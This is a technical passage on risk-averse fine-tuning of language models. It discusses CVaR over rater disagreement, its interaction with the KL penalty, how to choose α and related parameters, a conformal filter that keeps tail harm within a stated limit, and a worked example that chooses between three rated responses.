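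The results for larger models don't provide independent support either. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, each of the 60 scores for fixed-level policies equals the small model's score plus a constant (0.05 on safety, 0.01 on film reviews and 0.005 on toxicity). For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all 20 safety scores are higher than the small model's by 0.11 or 0.12. Separately trained models whose safety scores vary by about 0.2 between seeds would not normally differ so uniformly. Until someone explains this pattern, it is safer to treat the three sets of results as one set.

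A denser sweep varied the α given to the single policy while always measuring the worst fifth of its responses. The safety score was 8.42 at α = 0.12, 8.55 at 0.16 and 8.48 at 0.22, then fell steadily to 6.12 at 0.46. The curve is smooth apart from small fluctuations. Lowering α below about 0.2, the share being measured, brought little further gain, so someone who cares about the worst fifth has little reason to train for a smaller share. A second sweep changed the measured share along with α, and the safety score rose from 7.77 to 10.62. This rise is little evidence of a better policy, because the average of the worst 86% is never lower than the average of the worst 12%.

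All of these tails consist of a policy's own responses, scored by a model. The researchers suggest that people could check the results by scoring a set of responses to each prompt.

### How the KL penalty can hide or mimic caution

If the policy can represent any distribution over responses, the best policy under the objective above is the same at every α, a property the paper doesn't use.

The example from the previous section, in which everybody rates the three responses 1, 7 and 9, shows why. With equal starting probabilities and β = 2, the ordinary RLHF optimum gives them probabilities of 1.3%, 26.5% and 72.1%. The response rated 9 has become more common, so the KL penalty lowers its G to 7.46. The other two have become rarer, so the KL term raises their G to 7.46 as well. In general, the ordinary optimum gives every response the same G, so the worst tenth has the same average as the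 whole. Since CVaR can't exceed the average, and no other policy has a higher average G, no other policy can have a higher CVaR at any α.

The exact optimum is the same at α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, so differences between policies trained at these values must come from the limits of the network or its training. A developer who wants α to change the optimum can apply CVaR to the rewards alone and subtract the KL penalty afterwards. Risk aversion over raters doesn't have this problem if the developer combines each response's ratings into a cautious score before applying the penalty.

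Even then, a large β can make the effect of α hard to see. In the earlier example of responses A and B, with equal starting probabilities and β = 10, the risk-neutral policy produces B 49% of the time and the policy trained with CVaR at 0.5 produces it 53%. A developer who compared only these two policies might conclude that risk aversion has no effect. At β = 0.4, the shares are 27% and 95%.

The two parameters can also substitute for each other. The policy gives B 95% of the time with α = 0.7 and β = 0.095, and also with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4. A risk-neutral policy can look cautious because it started from a cautious model. If the starting model gives B 95% of the time, risk-neutral training at β = 0.4 only reduces that to 87%, even though A scores higher under the objective.

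A sweep over α alone can't separate these explanations. The experiment also needs a risk-neutral run at every β, and the policies being compared should have moved about equally far from the starting model.

### Tuning, caps and schedules

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* says that there appears to be no universally accepted procedure for choosing α. Regulation sometimes sets it, and otherwise people usually try several values. Studies of energy systems often use values from 0.1 down to 0.01, which are much more cautious than 0.5. Researchers could also estimate α from the choices people make under risk, but this would measure their attitude to gambles rather than how much weight a minority should get. The paper's own experiments include 0.5 because it is the middle of a grid meant to cover the range, which is a good reason to test it but not to deploy it.

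Developers most commonly set λ in a system like DARC by tuning it on held-out data. Zou and colleagues searched a grid of values on a development set for a balance between average quality and robustness, and used one λ for all prompts. This still requires deciding how much average quality to give up for a given gain in robustness. If the developer tunes λ to maximise the trade-off score, the score's weight of 1.99 on the spread sets this trade-off. It may be clearer to state the largest acceptable loss in the average, say 0.2 points, and pick the most cautious setting that stays within it on held-out ratings.

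A cap on the risk premium is easier to explain to people outside the project. If a response averages 7.5 and its CVaR premium is at most 1 point, its least satisfied group averages at least 6.5. DARC's relative cap can't be explained this way because it allows a different number of points for each prompt.

The number of raters can also set the parameter. In DARC's confidence bound, the penalty per standard deviation is proportional to √(log(K/δ)/n) for K candidates, n raters and an error probability of δ. Increasing n from 4 to 100 cuts this penalty to a fifth. This approach suits a designer who worries about estimation error rather than lasting disagreement among raters.

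A schedule can introduce risk aversion gradually during training. RA-RLHF gradually discards high-scoring completions, which is equivalent to lowering α from 1 to its target and lets the policy learn from its better responses first. Starting at α = 0.1 would waste most of the data, because a batch of 32 would leave only about three completions to learn from. Someone must still choose the target α when using a schedule. Risk-conditioned training instead mixes risk levels throughout.

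### Calibrating to a stated limit

A designer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to choose a risk coefficient. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from such a limit. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and calibrates a filter on its responses, in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of n prompts, generate several responses to each, and have people rate how harmful every response is.
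2. Score the same responses with an automatic harm model. For each possible cut-off, keep only the responses that score below it, and record the worst human rating among those kept. If none remain, the system declines to answer and the harm counts as zero.
3. For each cut-off, compute the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts, then add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the loosest cut-off for which the result, and the result at every stricter cut-off, is within the limit.

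The margin is z · σ/√n, where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence, σ measures how variable the CVaR estimate is, and n is the number of calibration prompts. For the worst tenth of prompts, σ is calculated by raising every harm below the 90th percentile to that percentile, taking the standard deviation of the result, and dividing by 0.1. If that standard deviation is 0.4 and there are 400 prompts, σ is 4 and the margin is 0.33. An estimated CVaR of 2.0 would become 2.33 with the margin added, which passes a limit of 2.5 but fails a limit of 2.2. Rarer harms need more calibration data for the same margin because σ is divided by the tail share.

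The filter guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that the CVaR of human-rated harm stays within the limit for new prompts from the same population. This holds whichever of the responses that pass the filter the system returns, and even if the automatic harm model is badly wrong. A poor harm model only makes the filter reject more responses, and rejecting all of them would meet any limit.

The introduction claims finite-sample guarantees, but the main theorem holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. Its proof also assumes that harm varies continuously, which isn't true of whole-number ratings or of the zeros recorded for refusals. Liang and Yu do present finite-sample guarantees for their image-generator method.

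The distribution that Chen and colleagues control combines prompts, the model's random choices and variation in human ratings, rather than isolating the spread of opinion about one response. If the human rating is an average over annotators, as they suggest it can be, the ratings from response A's two critics are averaged with the others before calibration. A developer could instead define each response's harm as the average over its least satisfied half of raters and calibrate that. The guarantee would then concern the worst prompts for those raters, but each response would need enough raters to measure that half reliably.

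### When 0.5 is a sensible value for human ratings

Whether 0.5 protects a minority depends on its size and on how much it stands to gain. Suppose a share s of raters would each gain g points from a safer response that everybody rates equally, while everyone else would lose l points. CVaR prefers the safer response when

α < s · (g + l)/l

provided that α is at least s. At α = 0.5, the group must exceed 25% of raters if it gains as much per person as the others lose, 12.5% if it gains three times as much, and 5% if it gains nine times as much.

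Having few raters, however, favors a larger α. To have at least five ratings in the tail, a developer needs 10 raters per response at α = 0.5 and 50 at α = 0.1. With four or five raters, 0.5 is about as cautious as CVaR can be before the score depends on one person. This is the best practical argument for 0.5, though it concerns the amount of data rather than what the minority deserves.

The choice of α also depends on how serious a low rating is. If it means a reader was bored or found the tone irritating, an α of 0.5 is probably cautious enough. If it means the advice could injure someone, mild ratings in the lower half can still offset severe ones in CVaR at 0.5. Lowering α would require far more raters than most projects have, so a separate harm measure with a calibrated limit seems safer.

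### A worked choice between three responses

Suppose twenty people rate three new responses to one prompt. D gets eighteen 9s and two 1s, F gets eighteen 8s and two 6s, and G gets twenty 7s. The first step is to compute CVaR at a few risk levels, such as α = 0.5, which averages the ten lowest ratings, and α = 0.1, which averages the two lowest.

| Response | α = 1 (average) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
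| D | **8.2** | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| F | 7.8 | **7.6** | 6.0 |
| G | 7.0 | 7.0 | **7.0** |

With three candidates, a plot of the chosen response's average against α is a staircase. The objective selects G below α = 0.2 (average 7.0), F between 0.2 and 0.6 (7.8), and D above 0.6 (8.2). The exact value of α matters only near a step, and 0.5 is well inside the middle range.

The designer can then compare the gains and losses at each step. Moving from D to F lowers the average rating by 0.4 points and raises the two lowest ratings from 1 to 6. Moving from F to G lowers the average by another 0.8 points but raises those two ratings only from 6 to 7. Most people who care at all about the two critics would probably choose F.

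Before settling on F, the designer should check how much the choice depends on the sample. At α = 0.5, D would beat F if fewer than 8.75% of readers gave D a 1. In the sample, two of the twenty readers did, or 10%. If only one had, D would have won by 8.2 to 7.6. Even with 400 raters, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between 10% and 8.75%. The designer would learn more by asking the two critics why they gave D a 1. If they misread the response, D is the better choice. If D gave them dangerous advice, F is worth giving up 0.4 points for, whether the true share is 8% or 10%.
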